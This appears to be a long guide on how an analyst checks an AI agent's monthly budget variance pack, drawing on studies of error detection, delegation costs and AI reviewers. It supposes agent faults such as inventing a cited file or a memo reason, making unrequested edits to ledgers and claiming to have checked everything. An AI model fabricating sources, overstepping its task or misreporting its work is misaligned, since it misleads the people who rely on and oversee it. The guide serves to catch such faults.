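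### Looking for unrequested changes

Files that the agent should have left alone should be identical to the originals. The analyst compares the twelve ledgers in the working folder with the copies she kept elsewhere. If the agent has rounded a posting or corrected a supplier's name, she replaces the file with her copy and checks whether the workbook used the altered version.

She reuses the account list every month, so she should compare October's version with September's and make sure she can explain every difference. If the agent needed to add three codes but the comparison shows five changes, she should find out why it made the other two.

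The workbook, deck and memo are new, so there are no originals to compare them with, but the approved September pack is a useful substitute. The headings, the order of the departments and the formulas should be the same in both packs, while the figures and reasons should differ. A missing row is much easier to see with the September workbook alongside than in the October workbook alone. Word's Compare command marks the differences between two documents. Many of the differences between the September and October memos will be legitimate, so the command is most useful when the agent has revised a memo that she had already read.

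### Formulas, ranges and units in the workbook

A workbook can show the right numbers but contain totals that won't update correctly when the data changes. To find them, the analyst makes a copy and adds $1,000 to one posting in each of the 12 departments. Each department's total and variance should rise by $1,000, and the company's by $12,000. If the Facilities total stays at $212,400, it is a typed number or its formula refers to the wrong cells.

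She then displays the formulas instead of their results. The formulas in a column should follow one pattern, so an exception stands out. She also checks where each sum begins and ends. A sum that stops at the last October posting is correct now but may leave out postings if November has more.

To check the units, she compares each figure with September's, which shows whether the agent has read a budget in thousands. To find a €9,000 subscription recorded as $9,000, she has to filter the ledgers for postings in other currencies and check the conversions.

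Automatic formula checkers are a poor substitute for this work. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that people inspecting spreadsheets found 54 of the 97 errors made by the original developers. Two inspection programs correctly flagged an error in only 0.25 percent of the opportunities they had. Newer software may do better, but a formula that subtracts the June budget is valid, and a program can flag it only if it has a record of which budget the company approved.

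### Tracing the memo to its sources

The memo contains fewer figures than the workbook, but each sentence may combine a figure, a cause and a judgement. A useful method is to list every claim beside its source. The reviewers in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) worked from a workbook of this kind, which gave each of the agent's findings together with its source and the agent's reasoning. The analyst could make one with four columns:

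| Claim in the memo | Figure in the workbook | Source of the reason | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities overspent because of the relocation | $48,000 over budget | Analyst's notes | All of it |
| Marketing overspent because of a trade fair | $19,000 over budget | Email from the head of Marketing | $3,000 of it |
| Training spent less because courses moved to November | $14,000 under budget | No such file | Nothing |

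For the last column, she has to read the source, because confirming that the email exists wouldn't reveal the gap in the Marketing explanation. She should also look for the missing file again before concluding that the agent invented it. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* notes that a link can be broken because a real page disappeared after the agent read it. Similarly, a colleague may have renamed the file.

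She should open every citation. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every model-generated reference by default. It accepts spot checks when a tool extracts material directly from documents, because models invent less then. An agent working from the analyst's folder is closer to the second case, but a two-page memo might have only a dozen citations, and the finance director may act on any of them.

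The form in which a reviewer sees the source also affects whether she notices errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. People with the explanations were also fast, but they were less likely to detect errors.

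The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer. But an agent defending its own memo does much the same thing. The analyst can ask it for the file and paragraph that support each reason, then read the paragraph herself. Irons and colleagues suggest that reading the full document may be safer for complex questions. If she reads only that Facilities paid $48,000 for a relocation, for example, she may miss a statement in the next paragraph that the landlord will refund half.

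### Checking the deck against the other files

A slide omits most of the detail behind its figures, so the analyst checks it against the workbook she has already corrected. She goes through the deck once and matches every number to a cell. If the slides round to the nearest thousand, so that $26,700 becomes $27,000, she should apply the same rule throughout. Otherwise she will waste time on harmless differences and may dismiss a real one as rounding.

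Charts need a separate check, because a PowerPoint chart can hold its own copy of the data. After a correction, the text on slide seven may give the new Travel overspend while the bar beside it still has the old height. She can open the chart's data and compare it with the workbook. She should also check where the axis starts. If it starts at $200,000, the bar for $212,400 will be about three times as tall as the bar for $204,000.

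Next, she checks the claims that don't contain numbers. For a title such as "Travel remains our second-largest overspend", she sorts the variances in the workbook and checks that travel is second. She should also read the speaker notes and any hidden slides, which can still contain old figures after the agent has corrected the visible ones.

Finally, she puts the main figures from all three files in one table. Any mismatch means there is an error. The same mistake may appear in all three files, so agreement is reassuring only for figures she has already traced to the ledgers or the budget.

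### What is missing

To find what the memo omits, the analyst has to work from the sources to the memo, because checking each sentence in the memo cannot reveal a missing one. For example, she can filter the workbook for variances above 10 percent of budget. If there are nine and the memo explains eight, one explanation is missing.

Omissions are hard for people to find. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, describes their detection rate as very low, especially when they come from misunderstanding the situation. They are also common. In one experiment that Panko cites, 31 percent of the errors people made while building spreadsheets were omissions. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The seven errors that every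 reviewer missed were all deletions.

The agent's list of assumptions also needs checking, because it may leave out the most important choice. Before reading it, the analyst writes down the choices that any October pack requires, such as which budget applies, which month late invoices belong to, which exchange rate to use and where new account codes go. If the agent's list doesn't mention exchange rates, for example, the agent may not have converted any foreign currency amounts.

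Someone who knows the departments does the final check. The head of Facilities can recognise a false explanation in seconds, even if it fits the figures and cites a real file. The analyst can send him only the paragraph about his department and ask what is wrong or missing, which invites more scrutiny than asking whether it looks all right.

The evidence is less clear on how much experience helps people find other kinds of error. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, although each group had only six or seven people. An older study that Panko cites found that experience with spreadsheets made people faster at inspecting them but no better at finding errors. Neither study measured knowledge of the business, which is what the head of Facilities contributes.

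### How many errors people find

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them. Panko puts their accuracy at 95 to 99 percent when they calculate, write or fill in cells. But in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected spreadsheets found an average of only 60 percent of the errors.

Some errors are much harder to find than others, which the average doesn't show. In one of the studies Panko describes, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and none of them found all 14. Fewer than 10 percent found the three hardest, and fewer than 60 percent found even the simplest.

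If the analyst read through all 400 figures and had a 60 percent chance of noticing each of the four wrong ones, she would find at least one 97 percent of the time but all four only 13 percent of the time. She might well correct two errors and feel that she had been thorough while the other two remained in the workbook.

Several people checking a file find more errors than one person does. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63 percent of the errors and teams of three found 83 percent. If three people missed errors independently, they would together find 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, although a team may also lose some findings when it combines them. Panko reports that the teams improved most on the errors that were hardest to find.

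Written documents have similar problems. In the proofreading studies that Panko summarises, people caught 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of more complex ones. A false reason in a memo can be harder to catch than a spelling error because nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

Panko recommends limiting an individual inspection to about an hour and 100 lines of program code, because people find fewer errors when they go faster or continue for longer. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), an earlier paper, allows two hours and 200 lines. If a figure takes as long to inspect as a line of code, 400 figures would need about four one-hour sessions. This is a good reason for the analyst to compare the figures with the pivot table and read only the memo.

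These experiments are old, and they tested people on spreadsheets that other people had built, so an agent's errors may be easier or harder to find. People also make errors in spreadsheets. Panko lists intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using, and 94 percent of them contained errors.

### Why finished work looks right

Good formatting can make people more confident in a spreadsheet without making it more accurate. In a 1996 experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson, people rated their confidence in four spreadsheets, each either long or short and either well or poorly formatted. They had the most confidence in the long, well-formatted one. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) points out that people should be less confident in a longer spreadsheet, since it has more places for errors. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) suggests that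 an attractive layout may also have contributed to overconfidence in its own experiment, but it didn't test this.

Reithel and colleagues measured confidence, so their result only makes it plausible that people find fewer errors in attractive files, because someone who already believes the figures has less reason to check them. A colleague's careful formatting is some evidence of careful work, since someone who has spent an hour on the layout has probably looked at the numbers too. But an agent can format a workbook in seconds without checking anything, so the analyst should not treat the layout as evidence about the figures.

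Reviewers can also miss errors when the method looks plausible. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses by an AI. They first looked at what the AI had done, and checked whether the result made sense only after something looked odd. If the steps are sensible and the fault is in the data, reviewers who work this way have no reason to look further. Participants who accepted wrong answers after reading an agent's trace gave much the same reason.

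Some people wait for such a warning sign before they check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75 percent of those who answered the question on checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. About 11 percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to see. The survey is more than a year old and covers ordinary AI use, and people may overstate how often they check.

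Doubt alone isn't enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17 percent where it was right. The analyst's doubt about the Marketing explanation helps only if she then opens the email.

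People who rely on AI can get worse results than they would working alone. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reviews an experiment that gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of those working without AI, 84.5 percent got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. Lijo notes that the consultants may have trusted the model too much or had too little at stake to check carefully. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so we can't infer much about current agents from the size of the drop.

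In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done something beyond running the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many had only rerun the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its work.

In one task, a program meant to calculate a member's balance ignored refunds. It gave the right balance for ordinary charges, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Overall, participants fixed the fault in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a specific risk in the task, and in only two of the other 31. People who check specific risks may also be better programmers, so the kind of check may not explain the whole difference. Still, the variance pack probably needs specific checks too, such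 as whether a credit note reduces the total. Checking only whether the workbook looks right is like testing the program only on ordinary charges.

A past success can also make people less careful. When a hidden fault came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed a correct task in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an analyst who catches a bad error in October and then receives a correct pack in November may be less careful by December.

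### Predicting the results before opening the file

One way to avoid trusting a file just because it looks polished is to write down the expected results before opening it. The analyst can do this while the agent is still working. From her notes and the September pack, she might predict a total overspend of $150,000 to $200,000, with Facilities about $50,000 over because of the relocation, Travel about $25,000 over, and Training within $5,000 of its budget.

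The evidence for this advice is encouraging but indirect. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which people had to engage with a task before they saw an AI's answer. They over-relied on the AI less often, though the extra step took more effort. The experiments tested AI decision aids, not agents that return finished workbooks. A written prediction should help in a similar way, because the analyst has to form her own view before the agent's figures can influence it.

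The invented pack gives a rough idea of which faults a prediction would expose:

| Fault in the pack | Result she would see | Would her prediction expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the Training ledger | Training has spent nothing | Yes |
| The agent reversed the sign of every variance | Facilities is $48,000 under budget | Yes |
| One department's budget comes from the June revision | Training is $14,000 under budget | Yes, since she expected a difference of at most $5,000 |
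| Travel is $31,000 over budget instead of $27,000 | A slightly larger overspend than she expected | Probably not |
| The agent recorded €9,000 as $9,000 | A small difference in Software | No |
| The memo invents a reason for a real overspend | The figure she expected | No |

Predictions therefore work best for finding large faults, some of which control totals would already expose. But predictions can also expose faults in the sources, which no comparison with the ledgers will find. If the accounting system has lost a month of travel invoices, every control total will match, but Travel will be far below what she expected.

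A surprising result may be correct. Training may have moved its courses to November, in which case her prediction has helped her find something the finance director will want to know. She should look for the cause before she changes the figure or accepts it.

Following the advice takes only a few minutes for someone who knows the departments, so it is worth doing even on this evidence. It will help someone new to the accounts less, because her predictions would have to be so wide that almost any result would fit. She can test her predictions by writing down a range for each department and recording how often the true figure falls inside it. If it often falls outside, her sense of what looks normal isn't a reliable check, and she should rely more on the totals and the department heads.

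## What checking costs and whether another AI can do it

An agent that returns the variance pack in 40 minutes hasn't necessarily saved the analyst any time. She has to brief it, check the files, and sometimes redo the work or deal with an error that she missed. The expected cost of delegating, in hours of people's time, is:

expected cost = B + C + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

B is the time she spends on the brief and C is the time she spends checking. The agent returns a sound pack with probability p, and her check finds a fault, if there is one, with probability d. If she finds one, she redoes the pack by hand in H hours. If she misses one, it takes up L hours of people's time later, for example because the finance director cuts the wrong department's spending and several people have to undo the decision. The formula leaves out the agent's running time because she can do other work while she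 waits.

Suppose she can make the pack by hand in 6 hours with last month's templates, and that B = 0.5, C = 1.5, p = 0.7 and d = 0.8 (all invented numbers). The result then depends on what a missed fault costs:

L = 40: 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 40) = 5.84 hours

L = 60: 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60) = 7.04 hours

At 40 hours, delegating saves her about ten minutes compared with doing the work herself. It breaks even at about 43 hours, and at 60 it takes an hour more of her time.

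Skipping the check would save 1.5 hours but raise the expected total time to 12.5 hours at L = 40 and 18.5 at L = 60. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever a missed fault would waste more than about 12 hours. A fault in a draft that only her own team will read may waste less than that, but a fault in a pack for the finance director probably wouldn't.

The formula is biased against delegation in two ways. It assumes that the analyst's own pack never contains a serious error, and that she always starts again when she finds a fault in the agent's. If her own packs, including the ones she redoes, contain a serious error more than about 2.3 percent of the time (one pack in 44), delegation takes less time on average even at L = 60. That is a low threshold given how often organisations' spreadsheets contain errors, although most of those errors don't waste 60 hours. If she can repair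 a typical fault in one hour instead of redoing the pack in six, the average time for delegation at L = 60 falls from 7.04 to 5.84 hours.

The chance p that the pack is sound also matters a lot, and she knows it only roughly. At L = 60, delegation becomes worthwhile once p reaches about 76 percent, and a trial on a few closed months is too small to distinguish 76 percent from 70.

### GDPval's calculation

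OpenAI's GDPval paper makes a similar calculation for 220 tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The paper assumes that the expert reviews every attempt and does the task by hand if the model's version is worse than a professional's. GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes per task and beat the professional 39 percent of the time, so the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes less than doing the task by hand.

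The table gives the speed of each approach as a multiple of the expert's speed alone:

| Model | Beat the professional | Model's running time only | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model but the only one that would have slowed the expert down, because the expert would so often have reviewed its work and then had to redo it. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert counting only the model's bill, but 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper with review and redoing included. OpenAI had advertised work "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" when it announced GDPval.

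Some assumptions make the savings look too small. The calculation assumes that the expert redoes every rejected task from scratch, even though other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing files "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or worse. The calculation also ignores the time spent reviewing a human professional's work. Other assumptions make the savings look too large, because the calculation treats review as perfect and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing files as catastrophic.

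Lijo replaces the assumption about redoing with a range. If repairing a rejected file took no time, GPT-5 would make the expert 3.56 times faster, so the true figure for this way of working is between 1.12 and 3.56. As long as review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model couldn't make the expert more than 3.7 times faster. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons. If its running and review times matched GPT-5's, the same formula would make the expert about 2.3 times faster, with most of the remaining time spent on review.

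### Time saved in real jobs

Workplace measurements show smaller savings than the makers' stories do. The largest experiment on office work tested an earlier Microsoft Copilot, based on GPT-4, with 7,137 employees of 66 large firms. The employees spent 31 percent less time on email and finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The reported results don't cover the quality of the documents.

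Time savings are smaller as a share of a whole week than on single tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8 percent less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, the figure was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, a minority reported savings above 20 percent, and a few said their work took longer. Both studies mostly concern assistants that answer one request at a time, so agents that work for hours could save more.

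Software developers have tested agents for longer, but even in software the evidence has become harder to collect. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The true saving is therefore probably larger, by an unknown amount.

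People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a survey from May 2026 (METR, 2026), people said AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR suspects the figure is too high, partly because its own staff, who know how badly people have estimated such gains before, gave the lowest answers of any group. Lijo calculates that the developers in the 2025 experiment misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The analyst should therefore time a few packs with and without the agent, including the checking, rather than trust her impression.

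### Faster tasks and business results

A company can complete more tasks without improving its business results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. The company reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience.

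The extra work moved to the reviewers, who each handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment. The company didn't have to reverse or fix a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality may not have suffered. But He and colleagues describe output as only a proxy for productivity, and the number of completed changes doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

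Developers described similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They reported shallow or missed reviews because AI-assisted changes were large and numerous. One could produce five changes a day but then had to deal with review comments and failed builds for all five. Another complained that "Leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes."

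Saving the analyst two hours is worth something if she uses them for other work or if the finance director can act sooner. If the director reads the pack on the same day as before and the analyst spends the time correcting an earlier mistake, the business gains nothing from the faster task. Her manager could record the hours she spends on the pack, the date it is final and any corrections made after that.

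### Rework for colleagues

In the formula, the person who delegates bears C, but someone else often bears L, which gives people a reason to pass work on unchecked. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab call the result *workslop*, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful, poor or wrong. In their September 2025 survey of American desk workers, 40 percent believed they had received some in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received.

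Fortune (2025) reports that employees spent just under two hours on each instance of workslop, which cost $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The annual figure evidently counts only the roughly 40 percent of employees who receive workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would be about $22 million a year.

Even the lower total overstates the harm from AI. One of the researchers told AB, an accountancy magazine, that each instance took the recipient about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. The recipient would have spent most of the two hours on the sender's work anyway, so perhaps a sixth of the $186, or $31 a month, is due to AI. All of these figures rely on people's memories and their guesses about whether a colleague used AI.

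In a survey by Zapier, which makes automation software, people who use AI at work said they spent about 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing its output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. Only 1 percent said AI made them less productive. Both answers can be true if AI saves the other users more than 4.5 hours a week, but the survey didn't measure the time saved.

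### "Counting the Bandages"

Lijo's paper, *Counting the Bandages*, takes its title from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo argues that most claims about AI include the time saved but leave out the time lost as a result.

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. On what Lijo calls the *stopwatch view*, the second analyst has saved more time. On the *ledger view*, she has passed the burden of the two wrong figures to whoever finds them.

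To compare time with errors, Lijo uses a *break-even defect cost*:

λ* = τT / δ

T is the average time the work takes without AI, τ is the share of that time that AI saves, and δ is the increase in the share of finished work that contains a defect. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, λ* is 600 minutes, so using AI is worthwhile only if an average defect takes less than ten hours to deal with. A reader who knows how long an error takes to deal with in her own office can use this result without relying on anyone else's estimate.

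The consultants whose accuracy fell with GPT-4 did work faster. Those given an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 without AI, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. At those rates, GPT-4 saves time overall only if each additional wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to deal with, which is little more than the task took without AI. A consultancy that gave a client a wrong recommendation would probably spend far longer than that dealing with the consequences.

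**How long to check.** Lijo also models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less than the one before. In the notation of the variance pack:

d = 1 − e^(−C/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The analyst should stop when another minute of checking costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent, which happens at:

C = κ ln[(1 − p)(L − H) / κ]

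If she finds 80 percent of faults in 1.5 hours, κ is 0.93 hours. At L = 60, she should check for about 2.7 hours instead of 1.5. This raises her chance of finding a fault to 94 percent and reduces the expected total from 7.04 to 5.89 hours, which makes delegating slightly better than doing the work herself. This assumes that a longer check keeps finding faults at the rate the curve predicts. If she can't recognise the remaining faults, the extra time is wasted.

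Someone who checks for the best length of time will let through the same share of faulty work whether the model is good or bad. With a better model, further checking stops being worthwhile sooner, so the person saves time, but the finished work doesn't improve until the model is so reliable that nobody needs to check it. For the pack at L = 60, that would mean a fault in fewer than about 1.7 percent of packs. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take more than 170 faultless packs in a row, which is over 14 years of monthly reporting.

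Trusting the model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours. A person who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work but loses 33.5 minutes overall, while someone who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses seven minutes overall.

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 separate sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. In each session, it reviewed a draft brief with nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter to June 2026. Each draft had either no errors or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period, a year-to-date figure or a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted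 each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check, the reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up no figures in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10 percent and above, it checked all nine figures in every review.

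He then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent but told it the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, none did. By the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

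The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and all the errors that got through were ones it hadn't looked for. The analyst shouldn't tell an AI reviewer how reliable the agent has been, and she should ask the reviewer for a record of what it compared.

Lijo also compared briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, and reviewed by Sonnet 5.5 with briefs that Sonnet 5.5 wrote alone. The reviewed briefs cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, and neither set contained an error. Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs, so the reviewer had none to find. The result shows that reviewing easy work from a reliable model can add expense and time without improving the work, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

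The experiment used nine figures from public accounts, planted errors and one reviewing model, and no people took part. Lijo works on an AI product and prepared the paper with help from Claude, and all the drafters and reviewers were Claude models. Checking a variance pack is much less uniform, so 100 percent detection after nine lookups does not show what an AI reviewer would find in one.

### Shared blind spots

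An AI reviewer is most likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models judging other models' answers marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, and so overrated models weaker than themselves. If the agent mistakes a column headed "Budget (rev.)" for the approved budget, a similar model reviewing the workbook may do the same and report that every variance is right.

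*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 64 of the errors (42.7 percent). One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7 percent) and missed the other 65.

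Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The mixed pair was only about four percentage points ahead of two reviews by GPT-5.4, a gap that could be due to chance. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Review by a different model helped more on documents than on code, where Claude's reviews of its own work scored highest.

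Starting a new session for the review takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which uses the same 150 errors, a review in a new session scored clearly better than a second review in the session that produced the work, but not clearly better than a first review there. Asking the agent to check its work a second time in the same session is therefore the weakest option.

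The reviewers also raised many false alarms. Only about 30 percent of their complaints matched a planted error, although some of the others may have pointed to real faults that Song hadn't planted. They did worst on omissions, finding at most about 20 percent of the planted ones, compared with up to 58 percent of factual errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because Song worked alone with Korean texts, nobody checked the automatic matching program by hand, and some of the older records couldn't be verified.

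### What the reviewer needs to see

Access to the sources matters more than which model does the checking. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three models at very different prices could check answers, with and without the documents the answers should have been based on. On one set of claims, the best model without the sources scored 0.587 and the worst model with them scored 0.775, where 0.5 is chance.

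In one example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant told a user that the passages it had found didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A reviewer that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When they showed the reviewer the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only the analyst's memo can't know that Marketing's trade fair cost $3,000, not $19,000.

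The reviewer needs the right source material, but not much of it. Given only the most relevant 11 percent of the text, the model still found 98 percent of the errors it found with the whole source. Giving it a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms, and so did numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint.

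Feedback from a reviewer without this information can make the work worse. Kumar and colleagues tested how well a system followed instructions, and it met 84 percent of its requirements at first. It met 70 percent after revising on the advice of a reviewer that hadn't seen the task, 87 percent after simply being told to revise, and 90 percent after receiving an accurate list of its faults. All three researchers work for a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they made from their theory failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than their explanation.

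An AI reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed research papers with 145 planted errors and found only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

But a reviewer told to look for errors may report some that don't exist. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted errors in financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 that were visible in the data it received and raised no false alarms on 43 correct statements. However, nine of the 14 complete test runs with various models were severely biased towards reporting errors. The models usually calculated correctly but mistook a harmless difference in a simplified statement for an accounting error. A conventional program with fixed rules raised no false alarms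 but missed errors that its rules didn't cover.

Lijo notes that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, used five experts to select the planted errors and limited the number per document to keep them realistic. The analyst can test a reviewer on her own work by changing a few figures and one reason in a copy of the September pack.

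### Review features and how to set up a review

OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's automatic check screen for dangerous actions, not wrong figures, so the analyst needs a separate review of the files. Song reports that OpenAI released a tool in 2026 that lets users of coding assistants have a different company's model review the work. An analyst can do the same by hand by giving the files to a new session in another product, if her employer allows her to share them there.

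Her instructions to the reviewer could read:

> Check this variance pack against the files in "Sources" and the requirements in "Brief". For each reason in the memo, name the file and paragraph that support it, or write "not supported". List every figure in the deck or memo that differs from the workbook and give both locations. List every requirement that the pack doesn't meet. For each fault you report, cite the source line that shows it. Finish with a list of what you compared and what you didn't. Do not change any file.

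She should leave the agent's closing message out of the review material, since its claim to have checked everything could reassure the reviewer. She should also read the reviewer's complaints before the agent acts on them, because a false alarm could lead the agent to change a correct figure.

### Which checks to automate

A fixed program is suitable for a check if someone can write down the right answer in advance. An AI reviewer is more useful when the check requires reading but the evidence is in the files. A person needs to answer questions that depend on knowledge outside the files or on what the company wants.

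| Question about the pack | Who or what should check it |
|---|---|
| Do all 400 figures match the ledgers and the approved budget? | Formulas or a script |
| Does the memo explain every variance above 10 percent? | A filter in the workbook for the list, then an AI reviewer or a person |
| Do the slides and the memo agree with the workbook? | A script for labelled figures, an AI reviewer for sentences |
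| Does the cited email support the reason in the memo? | An AI reviewer with the email, then a person for the important reasons |
| Is the reason true? | Someone who knows the department |
| Is the January budget the right one to use? | The finance director or someone she has authorised |
| Has the pack left out something the director needs to know? | A person, perhaps with suggestions from an AI reviewer |

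An AI reviewer adds little in the first row because formulas already compare every figure exactly. The formulas also replace much of the analyst's own checking, which both reduces C and raises d.

For the questions that require reading, an AI review is worth much more as an addition to the analyst's check than as a replacement for it. Suppose at L = 60 an AI reviewer catches half of the faults she misses, and reading its comments takes her 15 minutes. Then d rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the expected cost falls from 7.04 to 5.67 hours. If she instead drops her own check and relies on AI reviewers that find 57 percent of faults, roughly the result of Song's mixed pair, she saves an hour and a quarter of checking, but the expected cost rises to 9.52 hours.

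## Deciding when the result may be used and who answers for it

Before the analyst passes the pack on, she has to decide whether she has checked it enough for how its readers will use it. That depends on how much damage an unnoticed error would do and whether anyone could undo it.

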